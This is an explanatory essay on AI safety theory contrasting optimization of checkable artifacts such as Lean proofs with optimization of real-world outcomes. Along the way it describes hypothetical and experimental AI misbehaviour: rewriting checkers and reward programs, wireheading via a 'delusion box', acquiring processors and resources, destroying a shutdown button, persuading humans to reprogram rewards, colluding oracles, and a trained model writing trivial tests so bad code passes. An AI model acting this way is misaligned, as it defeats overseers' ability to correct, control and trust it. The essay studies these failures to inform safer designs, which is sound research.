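# Strong optimization over checkable artifacts versus optimization over real-world outcomes

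## What optimization is and what the dispute is about

Optimization is a process that reliably yields results that rank high by some measure and that chance would rarely yield. Natural selection does this, and so do engineers. Some AI systems optimize objects that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, programs, moves in a game, or designs for molecules. Others optimize for outcomes in the world, as when a trading system tries to raise the value of a portfolio. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think the danger grows with the strength of the optimization, whatever its object, while others think it depends mainly on what the optimization aims at.

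### Measuring optimization in bits

The usual measure of that strength comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of the possible results, from worse to better, and a way of counting them. Take the result that the process reached. Count every possibility that ranks at least as high, that result included, and divide by the total number of possibilities. This fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction, and its unit is the bit:

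optimization power = log₂ (all possibilities ÷ possibilities at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose a process chooses among 1,024 bridge designs and picks the best one. Only 1 design in 1,024 is that good, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so the choice took 10 bits of optimization. Picking the fourth best would have taken 8 bits, because 4 designs in 1,024, or 1 in 256, are at least that good. Each further bit halves the size of the target. An optimizer with 20 bits can hit a target of one in a million, as Yudkowsky notes in a companion post, *Optimization* (2008). His example there is a Toyota Corolla, which has very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, so even a mediocre car is highly optimized. The Corolla is still not optimal, because faster and safer cars exist.

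The number means little until someone specifies the ranking and the space of possibilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, replaces the plain count with the probability of getting a result this good if the process had not acted. One reader pointed out that getting a taco then takes few bits in Berkeley and many in a desert, and that choosing the right default is most of the problem. The measure also ignores how much better one result is than another, because it uses only their order. The review tries several ways to include degrees of preference, but each fails when the numerical scale or the worst possible case changes, and the problem remains open.

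The measure also doesn't count effort. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that, if nobody counts the trials, time or resources used, an exhaustive search will usually come out best. Yudkowsky's post distinguishes optimization power, which depends on how small the target is, from intelligence, which is optimization power relative to the resources used. He also concedes that nobody can compute exact values outside small formal domains. Comparing a search for proofs with a plan to change the world therefore means comparing a definite number of bits for the search with, at best, a rough estimate for the plan.

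### Artifacts, checkers and specifications

A sudoku illustrates the parts of a checkable task. The solver gets a grid of 81 cells with some digits printed and must fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Those rules and the printed digits are the specification, the formal statement of what a solution must satisfy. A filled grid is an artifact, an object that can be written down and examined. The checker is the procedure that accepts or rejects an artifact. For a sudoku, it tests each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks and compares the grid with the printed digits.

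A Sudoku solution is quicker to check than to find. A puzzle with 30 printed digits has 51 empty cells, which can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways. A proper puzzle has exactly one correct filling, so a solver that finds it has exerted about 162 bits of optimization. An ordinary computer can do this almost at once because the rules let it discard most fillings without writing them out. The solution is far rarer than a one-in-a-million outcome, but finding it changes nothing in the world beyond the puzzle grid.

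An outcome, by contrast, is a state of the world outside the artifact and its checker, such as patients recovering or a company earning more next year. A procedure can't check it just by reading an artifact. Someone has to wait, observe and rely on instruments, and the system pursuing the outcome may be able to affect all of these. Such a system also usually has to steer events as they unfold (control), whereas a sudoku program can try fillings and discard the bad ones (selection).

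### Proof assistants

Mathematics offers the richest supply of checkable artifacts because of proof assistants, programs in which people write mathematics in a formal language that a computer can verify. AI researchers often use one called Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example, which is to prove that b = a for two natural numbers a and b, given that a = b. The user applies tactics, small programs that each move the proof a step forward, until no goals remain. Lean then uses the tactics to assemble a proof term, a data structure containing the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, and passes it to the kernel. The kernel is the small core program that checks proof terms and, according to the Lean Language Reference, does nothing else. A faulty tactic can therefore waste a user's time, but it cannot make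 a false theorem pass. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to this part of Lean, calls the general principle the de Bruijn criterion. Under this principle, one can believe a proof by relying on the small checker alone, even if the search that found the proof had bugs. The kernel is small enough that outside programmers can write their own versions and recheck the same proofs.

That principle explains much of the interest in theorem proving among people who worry about AI. The search for a proof may be enormous and may run inside a neural network that nobody understands, but a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the search. The kernel checks only whether the theorem has a valid proof, which the manual's chapter on *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes from the question of what the theorem's statement means.

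### Training a model on a checker's result

A checker can also be used to train the system that produces the artifacts. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. When the reward comes from a program that tests the output, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3. For example, the model might write eight answers to one problem. The checker compares each answer with an answer key, or runs each program against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing answers are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. A common algorithm scales these differences by the spread within the group, then makes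 the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less. If all eight pass or all fail, the differences are zero and the group doesn't change the model.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the objective of such training equals the total probability the model gives to outputs the checker would accept, averaged over the problems. How that probability is divided among the accepted outputs does not affect the objective. Gupta and Joshi conclude that training amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including any false accepts, which are artifacts that pass without doing what the designer intended.

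Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded a language model for correct final answers and, apart from a rule about format, did not constrain how it reasoned. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. With a proof assistant such as Lean as the checker, the method needs no answer key. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, receives a formal statement and proposes proof steps, called tactics, one at a time, and Lean executes each. Each tactic earns a reward of −1 until Lean confirms a proof or time runs out. A 12-step proof therefore earns −12, and the system learns to find short proofs. Lean can also grade single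 steps, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) reports consistent gains on two standard problem sets from using both step and whole-proof grades.

### Why strong optimization worries people

Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future could not do humanity much good or much harm. Tasks that matter on a large scale, such as ending a class of diseases or protecting the world from other dangerous AI systems, are very small targets, because very few possible plans would achieve them. A system able to hit such targets has a great deal of optimization power. The worry behind the dispute is that this power carries over from one target to another. If it does, the system could also hit targets that people would hate, and any system strong enough to be useful would also be strong enough to be dangerous.

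*Relevant limited AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, poses the open problem of proposing an AI that is limited enough to be much safer but can still do something useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. Its example is a system that may output only proofs of theorems that people give it. A simple verifier in a sealed environment checks each proof, returns 1 or 0, and discards the proof, so people never read what the system wrote. The difficulty is finding a large problem that people could solve just by learning which theorems the system had proved.

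Concern about strong optimizers rests partly on the claim that they would pursue certain instrumental goals whatever their final goals are. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to another goal, and researchers call it convergent when it would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a paper critical of formal arguments on the subject, traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) and states it roughly as follows: a wide variety of agents will find power useful for achieving their goals, and hence will pursue it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that survival serves nearly every goal because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and that resources, information and better thinking increase what an agent can do, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky illustrates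 the idea with alien machinery adrift in space. An engineer who finds superconducting cables in it can see that they are superb at carrying electricity without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

The strength of optimization affects which plans an agent finds. For example, an agent might have the job of keeping a greenhouse at 20 degrees for a year and rank plans by their chance of success. Adjusting the heater does well. Also buying a spare generator does slightly better, and a plan that also stops anyone from unplugging the controller may do better still. A weak optimizer considers a handful of plans and chooses to adjust the heater. A strong one searches widely enough to find the higher-ranked plans, which involve money and protection against interference, even though neither is part of its goal.

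The steps here assume that the agent knows people might unplug it, has actions available that would prevent this, and cares about the small gain in probability. The "hence" in the general claim depends on all of these assumptions, and critics focus much of their criticism on it. The greenhouse agent also has a target in the world. By contrast, owning a generator would not make a program's sudoku grid any more correct, although more computing time may make the program more likely to find the correct grid.

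### Mild optimization

One response is to make systems optimize less. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses a "task-based" AGI, an artificial general intelligence that carries out short-term goals set by its users. Such a system should be able to paint all cars pink without turning everything within its reach into pink cars. *Mild optimization*, another LessWrong entry, uses the smaller task of painting one car pink. A mild optimizer would paint the car and stop, without continuing to work for tiny improvements in its score. Taylor and colleagues (2016) include mild optimization among eight topics in a research agenda, alongside the problem of removing instrumental incentives.

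Capping a system's score, the obvious way to make its optimization mild, does not work. Suppose a system scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars earn nothing. It can still raise the probability that a car is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999 by painting spares or guarding the painted one, and there is always some further step to take. Accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of success removes the pressure to go further. But it still permits the most extreme plans, since they also meet the threshold, and it permits building a second system that maximizes without limit.

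A more careful proposal is the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of possible results, measured against what would happen by default, instead of looking for the best one. In the terms used above, it aims at a target of 1 in 100, or about 6.6 bits, and does not aim for anything smaller. This quantifies how hard the system optimizes, but it also limits what the system can accomplish. As the LessWrong entry points out, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of good long-run results if they are very improbable by default. Like the limited AI discussed earlier, it gains safety by giving up usefulness.

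Mild optimization limits how strongly a system optimizes but still has it optimize for real-world outcomes. Another approach restricts the target to a checkable artifact, such as a proof, a program or a grid, and lets the search be as strong as the hardware permits. Which approach is safer depends on whether a very strong search for a proof is as dangerous as a weaker search for ways to change the world, a question researchers have argued over for years.

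## Searching among candidates versus steering the world

A program that searches for a proof and a controller that heats a greenhouse both optimize, but in different ways. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of processes and that people make mistakes when they confuse the two. Demski had no formal definitions and explained the distinction through examples.

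### Selection and control

Simulated annealing is the standard example of selection. An engineer might use it to arrange a circuit's components so that the wires are short. The program starts with some layout, measures the total wire length, then repeatedly changes the layout slightly and measures again. It keeps improvements and, early in the run, sometimes keeps a worse layout to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one. After perhaps a million attempts, it outputs a single layout. The program can construct and score any layout directly, and no layout's score depends on the ones tried before it. Only the final layout matters, so bad attempts use up computing time but do no other harm.

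Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It steers through a single flight, so it can't try a thousand trajectories and keep the best. Its sensors give partial feedback on the way, but the full result comes too late to change. Each turn also affects which later turns are possible, so a missile that veers too far to one side may no longer be able to reach its target.

Control can be very simple. A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a setting and switches a heater on or off. A plant runs on many such feedback loops, and Demski notes that it copes with complicated surroundings although no part of it seems to represent a goal. Even a guided missile may steer by a formula without comparing alternatives.

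These cases matter because Demski was answering a paper on mesa-optimizers, which are AI systems that become optimizers through training. That paper counted a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score high on an explicit objective. This definition excludes plants and any AI that steers events very effectively without searching. One of the paper's co-authors replied that a selector seems more predictable in unfamiliar situations, because it will still choose whatever scores well, whereas a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and conceded that "it is ultimately the behaviour that does the damage."

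### Why bits suit selection better than control

When simulated annealing is used to find a circuit layout, the search problem includes everything needed to measure optimization in bits: the possible layouts, the wire length used to rank them, and a randomly chosen layout as the baseline. A controller produces only one course of events, so an observer has to decide what the alternatives are, meaning what would have happened if the controller had acted differently or had not been there.

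Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within one degree of 20 all night. One observer compares this with an unheated room, which would stay in that range on, say, 1 winter night in 1,024, and credits the thermostat with 10 bits of optimization. Another observer compares it with a heater that runs constantly at a medium setting, which would succeed on 1 night in 4, and credits the thermostat with only 2 bits. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because the observers chose different baselines.

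The observer also has to work out what a controller is optimizing, since it may not contain an explicit goal. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines someone claiming that a mind wanted the exact random-looking string produced by 30 coin flips. He argues that assuming a goal is worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to justify the added assumption. Attributing a target of 20 degrees to the thermostat is reasonable because that one number predicts a whole night of readings. Assuming that a mind wanted the coin string predicts nothing beyond the string itself.

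A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that if optimization power measures how surprising a result is, then anyone who fully understood a system would find none of its results surprising, and nothing would count as an optimizer. Another commenter replied that the surprise is relative to the assumption that no optimizer is present, so understanding the system doesn't reduce it. This reply seems right, but the measure still requires describing the world without the optimizer, which is fairly easy for a thermostat and much harder for a company that has shaped its own market for decades.

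### Searches inside controllers and controllers inside searches

A chess program combines selection and control. Each move it plays is final and changes which moves are available later, so across the whole game it is a controller. Before each move, it acts as a selector, examining many possible continuations without affecting the real board. Demski considers this kind of internal search the best known way to build a very powerful controller. The program's quality as a selector depends on how good its choices are according to its own model, while its quality as a controller depends on its results in actual games.

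*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot controller that works in a similar way. It generates eight candidate sequences of movements, scores them in a learned model of the world, carries out the first two actions of the best sequence, and then observes again. Choosing the best of eight applies 3 bits of selection each time, whether or not the robot succeeds. Controllers without this selection step succeeded in roughly 65% of attempts across sixteen tasks, and adding it improved on comparable baselines at every level of randomness tested.

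Picking the best-scoring option at every step does not guarantee reaching the goal. A proof in *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) gives an example. A controller on the curve y = x² starts at (−1, 1) with its goal at (2, 4). In each round it can stay put or move right by at most 5/8 of a unit along the x-axis, and it picks the option that ends closest to the goal in a straight line. Its squared distance from the goal starts at 18. Moving to x = −0.5 would raise this to about 20.3, because the curve dips before it rises again, and every other permitted move also takes it farther away. The controller therefore stays put forever. It would arrive in five rounds if it aimed at a series of points along the curve, each within reach of the last.

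Controllers also operate inside searches. Time spent evaluating a candidate can't be recovered, so an efficient search has to choose carefully what to try next. In Demski's terms, it is a controller whose target is to find the answer quickly. The search wouldn't need to choose carefully if evaluation took no time, because it could check every candidate. When evaluation takes too long, it has to produce one answer without testing any, which is pure control. *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017) builds such a decision into a system that launches a simulated spaceship. A component called the manager decides whether to evaluate each proposed action with a model or execute it in the world.

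*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) formally models systems that generate, test, repair and discard candidates. At each step, the system's state includes the current candidate, the stored memory and the latest test results, and a controller selects the next operation until the budget runs out. Two systems with the same objective can end up with different answers because they can reach different candidates. The controller in an ordinary proof search affects only how the program uses its processor. If it could rent more processors, it would also be steering something in the world.

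A search can also produce a controller. *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) searches for controller settings for an electric drive. It scores each trial on tracking error, overshoot and oscillation, then deploys one configuration that balances them well. The search then ends, and the controller runs the motor. Training an AI agent follows the same pattern when engineers care about the finished agent but not about its performance during training.

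### Flint's definition and the location of the search

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* proposes a definition that doesn't depend on how a system works inside. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations toward a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A program that calculates the square root of 2 by improving an estimate step by step is one example. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer. A building crew also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall at night, the crew will put it back. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after something knocks it off course.

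Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the end state is, while Flint's definition depends on whether the system recovers from disturbances. A bottle cap keeps water within a tiny fraction of the places it could otherwise go, so a simple count of possibilities would make the cap a strong optimizer. Flint's definition excludes the cap because spilled water doesn't return to the bottle.

The definition includes some dull cases, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. The research wiki entry *Defining optimization* accepts this, treats agents as the more interesting class of optimizers, and acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition. Optimizers that work in one shot pose a different problem. To minimize (x − 3)², a program can set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve for x = 3. This doesn't look like selection, because the program tries no candidates, and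 it doesn't move gradually toward a target either.

Flint's definition counts both the square-root program and the building crew as optimizing systems. The program's target covers a few memory cells, while the crew's covers a house. They also differ in which disturbances they can recover from. The program can recover from an overwritten estimate but not from a power cut, whereas the crew could fetch a generator. An AI system that kept reaching its target after people tried to switch it off would be more robust by this definition, and also more dangerous.

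A search can take place in the world or in a model of it. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that weighs no more than a reference weight. They could search in the world by comparing the rocks on a balance, one at a time, and keeping the best so far. Or they could search in a model by weighing every rock, entering the weights in a spreadsheet, and running the same procedure there. Unlike the balance, the spreadsheet requires a record of each weight, and a wrong entry can produce a wrong answer, but it can also answer later questions about the rocks.

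This distinction doesn't match Demski's, because comparing rocks on a balance is selection but takes place in the world. A critic of the distinction also objected that a spreadsheet is a physical thing. For safety, the practical difference is what happens when a system tries a bad option. Weighing a bad rock is harmless, but testing a bad new drug directly on patients could hurt them.

### Four questions to ask about a system

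The table summarizes these distinctions for six kinds of system. It gives typical answers to four questions: what the system can vary, what its score measures, whether trying a candidate changes anything beyond the computation, and whether the system models the world outside its task. The simplest of the six, a SAT solver, looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

| System | What it can vary | What the score measures | Does trying a candidate change anything? | Does it model the outside world? | Class |
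|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | Values of the variables | Whether the formula is true | No | No | Selection |
| Chess engine | Moves | Estimated chance of winning | Only when it plays the move | Only the board and the opponent's replies | Selection for each move, control across the game |
| Proof search | Proof steps | Whether the kernel accepts the proof | No | No | Selection |
| Design search with laboratory tests | The design, such as a protein sequence | A laboratory measurement | Yes, it produces samples and uses materials | Partly, where it predicts how designs will behave | Neither cleanly |
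| Coding agent with internet access | Code, commands and network requests | Often, whether tests pass | Yes, on its own computer and possibly on others | Yes, to some extent | Control, with selection inside |
| System that writes plans | The text of a plan | Predicted results or a reader's rating | Not until someone acts on the plan | Yes | Selection in form, but about the world |

The design search resembles selection because researchers can propose any design and keep only the best. But each test takes time and creates a physical sample, which may be dangerous even if researchers reject the design. Experiments on living populations are closer to control. *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019) treats artificial selection as a control problem, with an experimenter steering an evolving population toward a target. Ideally, the experimenter would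 learn how the population evolves while steering it.

Demski considered natural selection an obvious case of selection. A commenter disagreed, arguing that it can only modify organisms that already exist, that their success depends on the others around them, and that the process has no final output. Slot machines with fixed odds are also hard to classify. No pull affects later ones, which suggests selection, but Demski counts choosing among the machines as control because the player wins or loses real money on every pull.

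The coding agent's class can change from one action to the next. It can rewrite a function and rerun the tests a hundred times with little consequence, but it can't reliably take back a message it has sent or a package it has published. Without internet access, much of its work would look like ordinary program search, even if the model stayed the same. Demski eventually suggested that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, and that some systems, such as game-playing programs, need both.

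Like a SAT solver, a system that writes plans doesn't change the world just by considering a candidate. But to score its plans well, it needs to predict how people and events will respond to them.

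## A formal property, a checker's verdict and an outcome as targets

Whether a theorem prover, like a system that writes plans, needs to predict events in the world depends on what it optimizes. The instruction "find a proof" can refer to any of three targets. The first is a formal property, being a valid proof. The second is the checker's verdict, the physical event of the checker reporting that it accepts the text. The third is an outcome, a world in which somebody has the proof.

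### Three objectives behind one instruction

Call the theorem T, and let valid(x) be 1 if the text x is a valid proof of T and 0 otherwise. Write P(event | a) for the probability of an event if the system takes action a. The three targets then give three objectives:

property: choose the text x that maximizes valid(x)

verdict: choose the action a that maximizes P(the checker reports acceptance | a)

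outcome: choose the action a that maximizes P(somebody has a proof of T by the deadline | a)

The property objective depends only on texts and the rules of logic, so no event in the world can change a text's score. The verdict and outcome objectives both rank actions by their predicted effects.

Suppose a prover with one processor and one hour has a 30% chance of finding a proof. Renting a hundred more processors would raise the chance to 90%. Rewriting the checker to accept anything would get the prover's output accepted 99% of the time without producing a proof.

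| Option | Property | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on its own processor | Scores each text it tries | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rent processors, then search | No score, because this is not a text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rewrite the checker | No score, because this is not a text | 0.99 | 0 |

If the systems can only search for proofs on their own processors, all three do the same thing. If they can also rent processors, the systems targeting the checker's verdict or an outcome do so. If they can also rewrite the checker, the system targeting the verdict does that and stops looking for proofs.

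The property objective keeps its advantage only while the system ranks texts. If engineers build an agent that ranks actions by the chance that its final answer will be valid, renting processors scores 0.90 again. The agent's only instruction is still to produce a valid proof, but its target is now an outcome.

A real prover also can't look up valid(x), so it has to rely on a checker. If the checker has a bug, a search can find an invalid text that the checker accepts, even without any information about the outside world. But such a search can only submit texts, and it never compares submitting another text with buying hardware or editing the checker.

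### The Riemann hypothesis machine

A well-known story about an outcome target concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, with suggesting that a program built to settle the hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly" originated with him. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a similar machine that converts the solar system into computing material, including the people who wanted the answer.

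The story assumes that the machine ranks its actions only by the probability that it will settle the conjecture, and that more computing power keeps raising that probability, even on a planetary scale. It also assumes that the machine has information about how to obtain computers and some way to act outside the one it runs on.

The motive comes from the first assumption. A machine that ranked only texts might know how to build a supercomputer, but building one wouldn't be among the options it compared. A machine with an outcome target but no access to the outside world would still have the motive, and people's safety would depend on keeping it confined. A tight deadline would also make people safer, because conquering the planet takes time. As with the greenhouse agent, a stronger search over actions makes things worse only because the target is already an outcome.

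Minsky himself found such scenarios hard to take seriously because he expected people to test an AI thoroughly before using it. But as the table shows, tests in which the machine can only search would not reveal its target. Testing might reveal it if the machine were offered extra processors and didn't recognize that it was being tested.

### Influencing the verdict

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives a hypothetical example of a system whose target is a checker's verdict. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was trained with a reward of +1 for a win. Russell imagines a far more intelligent version that works out that its board and rewards must come from something outside the board. It learns to communicate with the people there through patterns of stones and persuades them to reprogram its reward so that it always gets +1. If its target had been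 a won position under the rules of Go, which is a formal property, persuading them would have gained it nothing.

This failure is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their brains and forgot to eat. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied it in idealized agents with unlimited computing power. They added a "delusion box", a device the agent can program to change its observations before it receives them. A reward-seeking agent's reward is one of those observations.

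Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the box being real and expects an average reward of r, on a scale from 0 to 1, without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p, because the reward is 1 whenever the box is real. Ignoring the box gives at most p·r + (1 − p), which assumes a perfect reward whenever the box isn't real. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

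The goal-seeking agent also used the box, because Ring and Orseau defined its goal in terms of observations, and the box could often supply the right ones sooner than the agent could get them by working. An outcome target therefore becomes a verdict target when the agent can measure the outcome only through its sensors. Of the four types of agent they examined, only the one that sought new knowledge avoided relying on the box, because the box could give it no new information.

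Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent was equivalent to one whose only goal was to preserve its own program. The box already guaranteed full reward, so the agent could lose it only if something replaced its program. A machine that optimizes for a checker's verdict may therefore also seek protection and resources after it has secured the verdict. They presented these results as arguments, not theorems, and their agents maximize reward by definition.

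### Causal diagrams of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards, but such a path doesn't prove that the goal exists.

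A prover whose target is the checker's verdict can affect its reward through the text it submits. If it can edit files on the machine that runs the checker, it can also affect its reward through the checker's code, so changing that code becomes a possible instrumental goal.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to illustrate tampering. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially gives reward for rocks. Visiting a square that represents the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximizer sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

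One solution is for the agent to evaluate future plans with its current reward program, so that changing the program can't improve a plan's score. The result depends on how the agent predicts its own later behavior. If it takes into account that a corrected program would make it act differently, it avoids the user, keeps the faulty program and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow the current program, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the payment squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds, as the designers intended.

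This second version needs its own assumptions, including that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the program, for example, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

An agent can also feed the reward program false information without changing the program itself. In another version of the grid, it can stick pictures of diamonds over part of its camera. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, so that an agent that knew the pictures were fake would get no reward for them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with bad models would have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

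For a theorem prover, Hibbard's solution replaces the verdict target with an outcome target. The prover would gain nothing by rewriting the checker, but it would have the same reason to collect processors as the Riemann machine. Everitt and colleagues also stress that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of choosing a good reward.

### Ignoring one channel

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Jessica Taylor, working from an idea of Chris Olah's, proposed a way to make an agent ignore its effects through a chosen channel. Let B be that channel, such as the checker's code, and let C be the result that the agent's utility depends on. To score a possible action, the agent works out what state its actual policy would leave B in, then calculates the utility the action would produce with B held in that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores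 better under this test.

If the prover's policy leaves the checker alone, the prover gains nothing by rewriting the checker, because the calculation holds the checker's code fixed. But a policy of rewriting the checker also passes the test. With the rewritten checker held fixed, every action earns the maximum reward, so no alternative scores better. Unless tampering carries some penalty, the rule removes the incentive to tamper but still permits policies that tamper.

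Taylor's main example is an AI with a shutdown button and four options. It can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips, or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If the AI chooses to make 10, people press the button. If the button stays unpressed, utility equals the number of paperclips. If the button is pressed, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 for making paperclips.

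An ordinary maximizer destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, destroying it has no advantage, but no single action is stable. If the policy is to make 10 paperclips, people press the button, and then shutting down at once would score higher. If the policy is to shut down at once, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would score higher. The only stable policy is to choose between these two actions at random, with equal probability. This policy scores 5 under the rule, but its real utility is always 0, because the AI either shuts down when nobody has pressed the button or makes paperclips and people press it.

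A commenter on the same post found another problem. Suppose a coin flip determines whether people press the button, and the AI sees the coin before it makes either a paperclip or a staple. Its utility function rewards paperclips if people press the button and staples if they don't. If paperclips are worth slightly more, the AI makes a paperclip whatever the coin shows, because the rule discards the coin's information about the button. Taylor also expected the channel to be hard to define precisely in practice. For a prover, the channel might include the checker's code, the file that states the theorem, the log that records the verdict and the supply of processors. The agent could still exploit anything left out of the definition.

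### Oracles that nobody reads

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. Its answers still affect the world because people read them and respond. An oracle whose target is to be right may therefore choose an answer that comes true because people act on it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring an oracle only when nobody sees its answer. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and then people read the answer. Occasionally, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Let o be the oracle's numerical answer, F the true value, and I equal 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is:

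reward = −I × (F − o)²

The oracle can earn a better score only in worlds where nobody reads its answer, so it gives the expected value of F in those worlds. Since it has no advance information about whether its answer will be erased, people get the same answer when they do read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the actual and unread worlds side by side. The diagram has no path from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model.

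Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network as the oracle, predicting the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle's error fell to zero in the erased cases, where the public did not see its prediction, but not in the others. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the oracle publicly predicted 6, the company made 7.8. An oracle scored on published predictions could have been exactly right about this company by predicting 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but only by raising the company's profit from 6 to 10.5.

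The design has several weak points. Erasure stops the oracle's answer from influencing readers, but the scoring system still receives the answer and must resist manipulation. People must also be able to check an answer that they never read. For example, an oracle that predicts whether a treatment will work gives useful answers only if people still test the treatment after an erasure. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict what will happen after they read the second one's answer.

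Mathematical questions avoid the problem of self-fulfilling answers, since reading a proof doesn't affect whether its theorem is true. But a text long enough to contain a proof might also contain something that manipulates its reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design therefore limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. Dividing a longer answer among several oracles can remove this protection. If a message of up to 5 bits is safe, two oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer might collude to produce a dangerous one, unless people can check the first half before asking for the second.

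### Myopic training

Myopic training limits how far ahead training makes a system plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later, so a step that corrupts a later check can pay off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replaced those later rewards with an overseer's opinion of the action:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

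MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval reflects whether the overseer expects the step to be useful later, so the system can still learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer. Using Everitt's type of diagram, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but nothing later. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

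Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same feedback. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by bad code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they note that this may have affected what it learned.

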